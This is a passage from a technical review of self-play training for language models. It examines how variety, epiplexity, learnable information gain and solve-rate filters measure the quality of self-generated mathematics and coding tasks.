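Prism scored higher than R-Zero on all seven mathematics tests, including by 4.0 points on AMC, an American school competition, and 3.7 on undergraduate science problems. Adding only the coverage reward raised accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 from 79.6% to 80.5%, a gain well within chance for a test of that size. The map is also limited to clusters drawn from human problems, so it would place a new kind of mathematics in whichever cluster was nearest.

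The clearest evidence that rewarding variety helps a self-play solver comes from OpenSIR. Kwan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the reward for distance from earlier problems, using three seeds for each experiment:

| | Mathematics tests | General reasoning tests | Distinct concepts in its problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.6 | 14.3 | n/a |
| Without the variety reward | 26.8 | 14.5 | 3,328 |
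| With the variety reward | 29.6 | 17.0 | 5,914 |

All the training problems were mathematical. Training on them improved general reasoning by 2.7 points with the variety reward and hardly at all without it. This fits Jung and colleagues' finding that variety matters most on unfamiliar tests.

### Asking for variety

Simply telling the proposer to vary its problems did not work well in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems it wrote itself. The proposer normally writes problems one at a time throughout training. For comparison, the model wrote 6,400 problems in advance, 16 per request, with instructions to range from easy to hard. In a plot of the two sets along their main directions of variation, the problems written in advance were much more tightly bunched, and the solver learned less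 from them.

The authors suggest that models struggle to act on a vague request for diversity and do better with the numerical feedback of self-play. Their other results make this doubtful for arithmetic. When the proposer wrote problems one at a time but received no training, the solver still reached 93.4% on three-digit multiplication, compared with 94.8% when the proposer was trained every five steps, a difference within the variation between runs. The way they requested the problems in advance therefore probably did more harm than the lack of feedback, since a model that writes 16 problems at once can easily fall into a pattern. Feedback may have mattered more for algebra, where the solver scored 56.3% without proposer training and 60.0% with it, and for coding, where it scored 34.3% and 39.1%.

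### Are random tasks the most varied?

Variety alone does not make a collection good. Random strings of words share almost no phrases, so they would seem ideal if only variety counted, but nobody would learn mathematics from them.

The objection is right about measures of wording. A proposer that wrote gibberish would get a high Distinct-n and hardly any BLEU penalty. Measures of skill hold up better in one respect, because randomizing the numbers in a task does not change the skill it requires. A million sums with random digits differ in nearly every character, but one short program solves them all, so they count as a single task.

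Measures that compare questions by their programs work less well when the questions make no sense. R-Diverse instructs the code-writing model not to complain about flawed questions and to write a program for the most likely intended meaning. One example in the prompt asks for a velocity and includes an irrelevant voltage, and the sample answer just divides distance by time. This is sensible for comparing questions, but a broken question gets a program that looks as valid as a sound question's, and may count as something new.

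Measuring variety with gradients doesn't solve the problem either. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so 100 tasks that pushed a model in random directions would have a G-Vendi of about 95. Jung and colleagues avoided this by drawing all their sets from one generator of fairly uniform quality. In their mathematics results, the sets with the most unpredictable text, as measured by perplexity, tended to produce the worst models, which hints at what happens when quality varies more.

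A measure of variety can't filter out poor tasks, so a measure of difficulty has to do so. A filter on solve rates would discard nearly all the random levels that Rutherford and colleagues generated. It would also discard most gibberish, because the solver's answers to it would rarely agree.

How a system combines the two therefore matters. Prism multiplies its bonus for rare clusters by the difficulty score, so novelty can't make up for a question being impossible or trivial. OpenSIR adds the two scores, so an unsolvable question can still score points for being unusual. Even so, human raters found 47 of 50 OpenSIR problems valid by the end of training, compared with fewer than half at the start. But OpenSIR depends on a strict limit on difficulty. When Kwan and colleagues lowered the minimum agreement among the solver's answers from 0.5 to 0.1, GPT-5's answers matched the reference answers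 on 42% of problems instead of 71%, and the solver's mathematics average fell from 29.6 to 26.0.

Too much weight on variety may also do harm when the two scores are multiplied. Prism's MATH-500 score fell from 81.0% to 78.8% when its bonus was raised from 5 to 8. Mishra attributes the drop to the proposer targeting obscure clusters, though on 500 problems it could be due to chance. No weighting solves the problem with task D, because a hundred questions, each ambiguous in its own way, could all have solve rates near one half and look as varied as a hundred sound ones.

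## Quality as learnable information

On the fourth view, experience is good if it contains structure that the solver can learn but has not yet learned. The solver already knows the structure in task A. A hundred questions like task D would stay unpredictable however long the solver trained on them if the answer key chose between the two readings by coin flip. Like variety, this kind of quality needs no target tasks, but it is also supposed to exclude noise.

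### The shortest description

The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, holds that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description:

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model

An outcome to which the model gives probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits, so good predictions shorten the second part.

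Suppose a coin is flipped 1,000 times and comes up heads 900 times. A model that treats the coin as fair takes almost no bits to state, but encoding the flips with it takes 1,000 bits. A model with a 90% chance of heads takes about 10 bits to state the proportion and 469 bits to encode the flips. A model that lists every flip takes 1,000 bits and leaves nothing more to encode. The 90% model gives the shortest total description, at about 479 bits. Its 10 bits contain all there was to learn about the coin, and the other 469 record chance outcomes.

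### Structure for a limited learner

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turned this division into a measure of data. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T and find the program P\* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data X that the source might produce. The length of P\* is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that a learner with this much computing can use. The second term, calculated for P\*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the randomness that remains.

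A million zeros have almost no epiplexity or entropy, because one line of code prints them. A million random bits have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model simply gives 0 and 1 equal probability for every bit. English text has plenty of both, because a good model of it must hold a great deal of spelling, grammar and fact, and even then can't predict every word.

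The time limit matters because some data only looks random. A pseudorandom generator can expand a short seed into a million bits that no practical test can distinguish from coin flips. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and describe the whole string by the seed that produced it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a learner with realistic computing limits, such a string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. Similarly, a task may look like noise to a weak solver even if a strong solver can find a lot of structure in it.

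Experiments with cellular automata demonstrated the three kinds of data. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, with a rule that updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A language model was given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, it soon predicted almost perfectly, so there was little left to learn. Under rule 30, it made no progress. Under rule 54, its loss fell slowly throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

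Rule 54 suggests that a program can create learnable material without outside data, which ordinary information theory seems to forbid. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this objection to closed self-play loops in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They use the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else, to argue that a loop's weights can't gain information about a target ability without an outside signal about it. Finzi and colleagues reply that such theorems assume unlimited computing. Under that assumption, AlphaZero learned almost nothing when it mastered chess by playing itself, because the rules already determined everything it found.

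The two positions can be reconciled. A solver may already contain the information it needs in a form it can't use, and practice can make that information usable. Wang and colleagues also say that the theorem doesn't cover loops with a ground-truth check, so it would not apply to Absolute Zero, which uses a Python interpreter to check answers.

### Measuring it from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers train a neural network on the data and estimate how much it absorbed. In *prequential coding*, the network predicts each batch before training on it. The estimate of epiplexity is

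Σ (loss on batch i before training on it − final network's loss on batch i)

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Here are three invented cases, each with five batches of 1,000 bits:

| Data | Loss per bit, batches 1 to 5 | Final loss per bit | Estimated epiplexity | Remaining randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 50 bits | 0 bits |
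| Random | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Structured | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.55 | 1,050 bits | 2,750 bits |

The estimate needs little beyond an ordinary training run, but Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't rigorous. Prequential coding describes the data and the network together, and subtracting the data's description length is only a heuristic way to isolate the network's. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the missing proof by showing that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected area is at least as large as one formal measure of the network's description length.

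A stricter method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network. Someone with an identical copy of the student needs only about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits to reconstruct each piece of text, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions. The sum over all steps is roughly the length of a description from which the trained student can be rebuilt. *Requential Coding* (2026) bounds how far the description's real length can exceed this sum. The method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the loss-curve estimate. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but it ranks datasets in a similar order.

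A large area can be undesirable. Yang and colleagues found that it had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance on two image datasets. Someone choosing between models for fixed data wants a simple model, so the bits a model absorbs count against it. Finzi and colleagues are choosing data for a learner with fixed compute, and they count those bits in the data's favor because the learner might reuse them elsewhere.

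Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two orders. The final position is easy to work out when the moves come first, but when the position comes first, the network has to infer how the game got there. The position-first order had higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen positions first matched the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on a particular task, since the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to it.

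In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the link between epiplexity and generalization on ordinary text. They trained a separate small model on each of five sources, including web pages, code and scientific papers. The sources' epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with the models' average score on seven other tasks, though with five sources this is only suggestive. They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose which sources a 1.3-billion-parameter model should train on next. The model averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for an earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection.

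### Epiplexity in a self-play loop

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, by Liu, Qi, Du and He, applies the measure to Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task. The solver predicts a program's output in deduction, finds an input that would produce a given output in abduction, and writes the program from example inputs and outputs in induction.

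In the first experiment, three language models wrote tasks, and learners of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on them. The datasets were small, so each learner made several passes. With repeated passes, unlike a single pass, a network can lower its loss on random data by memorising it, which would inflate the estimate of structure. Liu, Qi and colleagues therefore took the estimate from the pass with the shortest total description. This should limit the problem, because memorising lengthens the model's part of the description without improving predictions on the held-out tasks.

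Induction tasks had much higher epiplexity than the other two kinds. Stronger proposers produced tasks with more learnable information. Measured epiplexity rose and then fell as the learner grew. Liu, Qi and colleagues suggest that the largest learners memorised the tasks instead of finding patterns, and they compare the fall to one that Finzi and colleagues saw with automata. But Finzi and colleagues attribute that fall to the network finding a shorter, exact rule, which is nearly the opposite of memorising. A large pretrained learner may also have already known more of the structure and had less to learn. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

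The second experiment followed a 3-billion-parameter model through nine rounds of self-play. These are the epiplexity estimates, in thousands of bits:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |
| Abduction | 49 | 49 | 49 | 163 | 50 | 178 | 181 | 183 | 49 |
| Deduction | 146 | 156 | 149 | 157 | 45 | 45 | 152 | 152 | 160 |

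The solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task over the same period, including from 0.15 to 0.94 on abduction. The paper concludes that a rising reward can hide an unstable supply of learnable information. It also describes all the rewards as rising, although the proposer's reward on abduction fell from −0.15 to −0.46.

In each row, the estimates jump between two levels with almost nothing in between. Real changes in the tasks would probably produce a wider spread of values. The method measures epiplexity at the end of whichever pass gives the shortest description, so a tiny change in the data could move the choice from one pass to the next and multiply the estimate. If that happened, the jumps are due more to the estimator than to the proposer.

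The paper argues more broadly that self-play can keep improving a model only if learnable information rises from round to round, but neither experiment tests this. It proposes achieving this rise by feeding the solver's gains back into the proposer and verifier, increasing the model's size and reasoning time, and having the proposer seek out new material from outside. No run applies any of these proposals. The paper reports rewards but no test scores for the nine-round experiment, so the results can't show that unstable information harmed the solver. The requirement for a rise in every round also seems too strong, since a solver that met a constant 50,000 bits of new structure per round would keep learning. Liu, Qi and colleagues do caution that epiplexity is not yet widely validated and can't replace measures of accuracy.

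### Comparing one round with the last

Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, which they call *learnable information gain*. After each round, they take a fresh copy of a 160-million-parameter language model, the *proxy*, and train it for one pass on that round's questions and answers. They then compare its average loss per token on the next round with its loss on the round it has just seen:

gain = proxy's loss on the new round − proxy's loss on the old round

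If the new round is harder to predict, it presumably contains something that the old round did not.

The gain has a neat decomposition. Let p_old and p_new be the distributions that the two rounds come from, and let q be the proxy's distribution. The average loss of q on data from any distribution p is H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), the data's own entropy plus a penalty for the mismatch. Therefore

gain = [H(p_new) + KL(p_new ‖ q)] − [H(p_old) + KL(p_old ‖ q)]

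If the proxy has learned the old round perfectly, q equals p_old, the last divergence is zero, and

gain = KL(p_new ‖ p_old) + H(p_new) − H(p_old)

Suppose a proposer writes only two types of task, and each task counts as a single outcome. In the old round, 90% of tasks are the first type and 10% are the second. In the new round, the two types are equally common. The proxy's loss is 0.33 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) on the old round and 1.20 on the new one, so the gain is 0.88 nats. Of this, 0.51 comes from the divergence and 0.37 from the increase in entropy.

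Identical rounds always have zero gain, but the gain can also be zero when the rounds differ. This happens if the order is reversed, so that the proposer goes from an even mix to writing nearly all its tasks of one type. A proxy trained on the even mix gives each type a probability of one half, so its loss on every task is 0.69 nats whatever the new mix is. The divergence of 0.37 and the entropy change of −0.37 then cancel. A move from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) gives a gain of −0.12.

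The gain is also measured only against the previous round. A proposer that alternated between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would score 1.76 nats each time, even though each round repeated what the solver had seen two rounds earlier.

### A fifteen-round run

Wang and colleagues tested the gain as a warning sign on a 4-billion-parameter model that trained on mathematics for 15 rounds. The gain reached zero at round 3 and then hovered around it. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. They say the decline began in round 9, but in their figures accuracy was already down to 38.3% in round 8.

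Four common signals fluctuated without giving any warning: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's choices, and two measures of varied wording (Distinct-n and one based on BLEU). But the number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 at the peak to 1.4 at the end, so variety was shrinking in a way that measures of wording miss.

The paper introduces this run as R-Zero but later labels it "Vanilla", a plain loop that checks answers against the correct ones rather than the majority vote. In a separate R-Zero run, accuracy peaked at 48.7% in round 9. For the plain loop, R-Zero and four other methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. With a different model family and with coding tasks, it fell below that level one round before the peak.

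Wang and colleagues use this warning to stop training once the gain has stayed below the threshold for two rounds in a row. The resulting models scored an average of 46.3% over the six runs, compared with 39.0% for models trained for all 15 rounds. Stopping based on accuracy on held-out problems did slightly better, at 47.0%. The gain is therefore most useful when there are no held-out problems with answers.

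The warning can also fail when the subject changes. In a run that switched from mathematics to coding, a proxy trained on the last mathematics round gave its warning two rounds after the peak. Retraining the proxy on the first coding round returned the warning to one round before the peak.

### Does information gain reward noise?

Epiplexity excludes noise because training on noise doesn't make new noise easier to predict. Wang and colleagues measure only how badly a proxy model of the old round predicts the new one, and never check whether the proxy could learn the new round. Nothing is harder to predict than random text, so if a proposer drifted from sound problems to gibberish, the gain would jump while the experience became worthless, and the stopping rule would let training continue. The gain would return to zero once two successive rounds were equally random.

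This matters more in the ATRI training method because it also uses the score to weight individual questions. A question's weight is its loss under the proxy minus the average loss on the previous round's questions, or zero if the difference is negative. The weight multiplies the question's advantage in the proposer's update. Suppose the previous average was 1 nat per token. A new but sensible question at 1.5 nats has a weight of 0.5, and a garbled one at 6 nats has a weight of 5. If both have the same positive advantage, the garbled question has ten times the influence on the update.

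The rest of the system must therefore keep garbled questions from getting positive advantages. ATRI keeps R-Zero's reward, which favours questions where about half the solver's answers agree, and gives no reward to questions that fail a format check. The solver then trains only on questions whose agreement falls within a band around one half. These checks should catch most gibberish, and when they do, the weighting helps, because a large weight on a negative advantage pushes the proposer away from such questions more strongly. Task D would pass every check, and if its wording were unusual, ATRI would give it extra weight.

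The published tests do not settle the question. When Wang and colleagues equalised text lengths and standardised formatting, the stopping round rarely changed, but they never added pure noise to a round. Their main results suggest that noise didn't overwhelm the method in practice. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, the full method scored 53.6, compared with 52.5 for the stopping rule without weighting and 50.2 with neither. Most of the gain came from the stopping rule, where overvaluing noise would do less damage than in the proposer's reward.

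Su and colleagues used a similar score as the reward when they trained one copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write text for another copy to learn from. Their epiplexity-based reward was the fall in the learner's loss on a mixture of earlier text and the current batch. When the fall in loss was measured only on the current batch, the generator drifted towards noise. GPT-2's perplexity was 170 for these samples, compared with 58 under the epiplexity reward and 25 for real text. A reward for predictable text instead produced samples full of repetition.

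However, the cleaner text brought little measurable benefit. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the learner averaged 76.7 with the epiplexity reward, 76.3 with the reward that drifted towards noise, and 76.0 when the generator received no training. Su and colleagues consider these differences small compared with the variation between runs.

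## Does an intermediate solve rate show that a task will teach?

Most of the systems described so far use the solve rate somewhere, including INFUSER, Prism and ATRI, which are built on other ideas of quality. They all rely on two assumptions that are less certain than the formulas make them seem: that a few attempts can measure the rate, and that the rate is related to learning.

### What a few attempts can measure

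A filter that discards tasks with no successes in eight attempts loses nearly half of those with a true solve rate of 0.1 through bad luck. The learnability score also comes out too low on average. If p̂ is the fraction of successes in n attempts, its mean is p and its variance is p(1−p)/n, so the mean of p̂² is p² + p(1−p)/n. Subtracting this from p gives

mean of p̂(1−p̂) = p(1−p) · (1 − 1/n)

With eight attempts, the estimate averages seven eighths of the true score, and multiplying it by n/(n−1) removes the bias. The correction can change a ranking only when tasks had different numbers of attempts. At p = 0.5, for example, the uncorrected score averages 0.19 with four attempts and 0.24 with 32.

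Choosing the tasks with the best scores causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a proposer writes 900 tasks with p = 0.1 and 100 with p = 0.5. The solver attempts each one eight times, and the system keeps every task with three, four or five successes. It will keep about 71 of the 100 tasks with p = 0.5, along with about 34 of the harder ones that the solver happened to solve more often than usual. About a third of the training set is then much harder than its measured solve rates suggest. The average learnability score of the chosen tasks appears to be 0.24 but is actually 0.20. The problem gets worse as good tasks become rarer. Running the solver again on the chosen tasks and counting only the new attempts gives an estimate without this selection bias.

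Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how unstable such labels are. They used 1,023 problems from the MATH collection and a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which they trained five times with different random seeds. They called a problem hard if its solve rate was 0.1 or less. They measured agreement between two separate evaluations of the same model as the number of problems both labeled hard, divided by the number at least one labeled hard. They used 128 attempts at each problem to estimate the distribution of true solve rates, then calculated the agreement expected with other numbers of attempts. The last column converts this agreement to a more familiar form.

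| Attempts per problem | Expected agreement | Problems in common between two lists of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84 |
| about 40 | 0.80 | 89 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 | 95 |
| 2,111 (projected) | 0.95 | 97 |

To test the calculation, they fixed two predictions before collecting the data. They predicted an agreement of 0.81 for 40 attempts and measured 0.85. For 64 attempts, they predicted 0.84 and measured 0.87. The agreement is low because many problems have true solve rates close to 0.1, where one more success changes the label. Another model or threshold would give different numbers. A system that keeps tasks with solve rates between 0.25 and 0.75 has two thresholds that tasks can cross instead of one.

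Agreement also depends on how a system combines its attempts. When Chakma and colleagues pooled 128 attempts into one estimate, agreement was 0.88. When they split the same 128 into four blocks of 32 and counted a problem as hard only if it was rated hard in all four blocks, agreement fell to 0.79.

Unstable labels may do less harm in training than these figures suggest. Removing one version of the hard set took away 5.0% of the usable training signal, and removing another took away 27.6%, yet the two versions led to models less than one point apart in accuracy. With five runs of each, the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so it doesn't prove that the labels are harmless. But a filter that is often wrong about single tasks can still improve the tasks on average, which may be enough for training, though not for claims about particular tasks.

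A solve rate also depends on the solver and the test settings, and more attempts can't fix that. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorted mathematics problems into those that a solver never, sometimes or always solved. Changing only the solver moved 32.3% of the problems to a different group, though some of them would probably have moved in a second test of the same solver. Many problems had looked too hard only because the limit on answer length was too low. Raising it from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for the same solver cut the share of problems it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%.

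### Problems that succeed but don't improve

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that many problems with similar solve rates improve at different speeds, so the solve rate doesn't predict learning well. They trained three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics and followed the hard problems, which each model had solved less than 10% of the time at the start. Some of these improved smoothly. Others, which they called "unlearnable", earned at least one reward during training but still had a solve rate below 10% at the end of all three runs. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 14% to 32% were learnable.

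To test whether the model failed to learn some problems because it succeeded on them too rarely, Chen, He and Zhao replayed stored successes so that every problem contributed exactly one correct and seven incorrect attempts to each update. The gap between the learnable and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained when they used groups of 64 attempts, supervised training on correct solutions, or looser limits on the size of each update.

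They concluded that the model represents these problems badly, because the gradients from correct attempts at unlearnable problems had little in common with those from other problems, and the correct attempts tended to contain poor reasoning. The first finding suggests that training on other problems wouldn't help. As an example of the second, one problem asks for the volume of the region where |x+y+z| + |x+y−z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The model got the correct answer, 32, by squaring 16 to find the area of a square that doesn't exist and then dividing by 8 without justification, which would still earn full reward from a verifier that checks only the answer.

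The most worrying result for systems that write their own tasks is that practice on related problems barely improved the small model's performance on the unlearnable ones. GPT-5 wrote five similar problems for each unlearnable problem, as well as subproblems whose answers would lead to its solution. The small model learned the subproblems faster than it had learned the ordinary learnable problems. Problems that look alike to a person can have quite different gradients.

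Chakma and colleagues reanalysed the same groups of problems and found that the "unlearnable" ones do improve, but slowly. Their average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for the learnable problems and 0.380 for the easy ones. In separate tests with 256 attempts per problem, the solve rate on the unlearnable problems rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in every run, more than would be expected from the reward figures. The runs had a shorter limit on answers than the original ones, so this isn't an exact replication, but the results seem inconsistent with the label "unlearnable".

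The list of slow problems was also unstable. The original rule excludes any problem that earned no reward in at least one run. Applied to five runs, it kept 74 of the 292 problems with low solve rates. Excluding only problems that earned no reward in any of the five runs kept 228, and using a single run kept between 145 and 150. Of the 218 problems the original rule excluded, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts. Testing one model twice reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between runs, so most of it came from sampling.

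The gradient evidence has a similar weakness. Each problem's gradient is an average over correct attempts, and the unlearnable problems had a median of 8 correct attempts out of 200, against 65 for the easy ones. Averaging over fewer attempts leaves more noise, which makes gradients look less alike. Suppose, for example, that every problem has the same true gradient, and each attempt adds random noise with 20 times its squared length. The cosine similarity between two problems' averages would be about 0.76 with 65 attempts each, but about 0.29 with 8.

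When Chakma and colleagues used 11 correct attempts for every problem, the easy problems' similarity was 1.5 times that of the unlearnable problems, down from 2.3 times. About half the gap had therefore come from unequal numbers of correct attempts. Some real difference seems likely, but the comparison left out 43 of the 71 unlearnable problems because they had too few correct attempts, so the gap for the whole group could be larger or smaller.

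A shortage of updates can't explain all of the slowness either. The unlearnable problems produced mixed groups less often, but 35 of the 156 produced them at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Bad reasoning behind correct answers remains a plausible cause, but Chakma and colleagues couldn't check for it because they hadn't stored the attempts.

### Predicting which problems improve

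In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) asked how well anything measured before training can predict how much a model will improve on a problem. He compared 18 trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models on up to 1,532 competition problems. Each trained version attempted each problem 64 times, and the starting models usually made 256 attempts. The main analysis covers the problems that a starting model solved at least once but less than about 10% of the time.

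A weak correlation could mean either that the predictor is poor or that improvement is random. To distinguish these, Duan checked whether independent training runs improved the same problems, and found that they largely did. He used the agreement between runs to calculate a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach with the average gain.

| Measured before training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
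|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average likelihood of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Solve rate of a larger related model | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Dividing a measure's squared correlation by the squared ceiling gives the share of the predictable variation that it captures. The solve rate captured about 4% on one model and 10% on the other, while the best measure or combination of measures captured 30% and 24%. Improvement was therefore far from random, but the solve rate captured little of what could be predicted.

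The narrow range of rates, from just above 0 to 0.1, would weaken any correlation, but for the DeepSeek model Duan also reports correlations on easier problems. For solve rates between 10% and 50%, where p(1−p) rises steeply, the correlation with improvement was only 0.11. Above 50% it was −0.79, mostly because a problem that the model already solves 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. The solve rate therefore helps identify problems with no room left to improve, but it ranks the rest poorly.

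The gains of another trained version of the same model predicted a new run's gains better than all the earlier measures combined, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 on the two models, compared with 0.33 and 0.17. This works only when both runs start from the same model. On problems that both models sometimes solved, the two models' gains correlated at just 0.25, so which problems improve depends mainly on the model. Labels for topic, solution length and the need for a key insight predicted almost nothing.

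The study measured which test problems a model gets better at, so it doesn't show which problems improve a model when used for training. Testing whether a task teaches requires training on one set of tasks and measuring performance on another.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes and recorded how the reward on each problem changed. Among problems with similar starting solve rates, the reward rose steadily on some and stayed flat or declined on others. They then trained a fresh model on only the 41% of problems that had responded to training. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks matched that of a model trained on the whole set, in 3.6 times fewer steps.

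The solve rate alone could have provided part of that saving, because the excluded problems include those the model had already mastered and those it never learned to solve. But Zhou and colleagues report that the labels also predict usefulness among problems with matching initial solve rates. The labels were also fairly stable. For 256 problems that appeared in two separate runs, they agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chakma and colleagues found instability, and the difference is probably due to the amount of data, since Zhou and colleagues' 20 passes with 16 attempts each give 320 attempts per problem.

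A full training run is an expensive way to choose training problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore train briefly on a small sample, test the model on every problem before and after, and score each problem as

(1 − early solve rate) × max(0, late solve rate − early solve rate)

Suppose two problems both start with a solve rate of 0.2, and one rises to 0.6 while the other doesn't change. The new score is 0.32 for the first and 0 for the second, whereas the learnability score, p(1−p), is 0.16 for both. The new score still uses the solve rate to measure the room for improvement, but it also measures whether the solve rate rose, instead of assuming that it will rise on problems of intermediate difficulty.

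Lu and colleagues provide the clearest case of generated tasks that were similar in difficulty but differed in how much they taught. They had stronger models write new problems from one set of seed problems in two ways. The simple method asks for variations on a seed. Their own method breaks a seed into easier subproblems, writes harder versions of the easiest ones, and combines these into a new problem. Both sets passed the same filter, which required between one and seven successes in eight attempts and at least one correct answer within the length limit. After training on equal numbers of problems, the solver averaged 63.9 with the simple variations and 69.2 with the recombined problems. Training on the seeds themselves gave 65.3. The two sets could have had different mixes of solve rates within the filter, but a gap of five points is more likely due to the reason Lu and colleagues give,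 which is that many of the simple variations were shallow copies.

### What a solve-rate filter is worth

Filtering tasks by intermediate solve rate can be useful even if the rate is a poor predictor of what a task will teach, provided the pool contains enough worthless tasks. Lu and colleagues assembled about 78,000 published mathematics problems and found that a strong solver, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for only 12.2% of them. It solved most of the rest every time. Training on the full collection raised its average on eight benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8.

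Filtering may add almost nothing when the pool of problems is better matched to the model. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared uniform random sampling with eight methods of selecting or reweighting problems, using the same GRPO recipe throughout. Uniform sampling raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.8 points. The eight methods' averages differed by less than a point, and none was reliably better than uniform sampling. There was no clear winner on an 8-billion-parameter model from another family either. Bae and colleagues' gain of almost four points from narrowing the band of solve rates looks unusually large by comparison.

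Self-generated tasks probably resemble the first case more than the second. An untrained proposer hasn't been optimized to write problems at the solver's level, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment the solver failed all eight attempts on more than half of the verified problems. A filter should therefore help more in self-play than on a carefully chosen human-written collection.

### Hard problems or medium ones?

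Experiments with human-written problems disagree about which solve rate is best. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained each of three models on different tenths of GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, with equal numbers of problems, attempts and updates. The hardest tenth raised test accuracy by 34 to 39 points, the middle tenth by 24 to 29, and the easiest by 3 to 15. A random tenth raised it by 29 to 36 points and beat the middle tenth for every model.

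*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that problems of medium difficulty helped most and hard ones least when training models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the whole collection.

Much of the conflict arises because the two papers define "hard" differently. Pikus and colleagues used it for the tenth of problems with the fewest successes, judged from only five attempts per problem. Their models could soon solve most of the collection. In training, the hardest tenth produced mixed groups in 30% to 40% of steps, compared with 19% to 25% for the middle tenth and under 8% for the easiest. The hard problems kept an intermediate solve rate longest. In the other paper, a hard problem is one that the starting model failed in all eight attempts, so most groups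 would contain no success to learn from.

Training on rare successes on such problems can also harm a model. The second paper trained models on one problem at a time, with ten problems from each difficulty level. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved performance on other problems. Some hard problems helped, but many made the model worse. In one case, the model had correctly answered a geometry question with "40" and no reasoning, so training reinforced answering without reasoning.

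The best rate also depends on what the solver should get better at. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on hard, easy or all problems from MATH, after removing those that even the trained model couldn't solve. They then measured pass@128 on three tests:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
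| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Training on hard problems did little more than preserve the range of problems the model could solve, with a gain of one problem on MATH-500. Training on easy problems reduced that range on all three tests, even though training reward rose much more on easy problems than on hard ones. A developer who chose between the two sets by the rise in training reward would therefore have chosen the worse one.

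Nguyen and colleagues then continued the hard-problem training from 512 to 2,048 steps. The model solved more and more of the problems it had never solved before training, but it lost the ability to solve easier ones, and its overall pass@128 fell. Hard problems are therefore useful for extending a solver to new problems, provided that something else in the training preserves its old skills.

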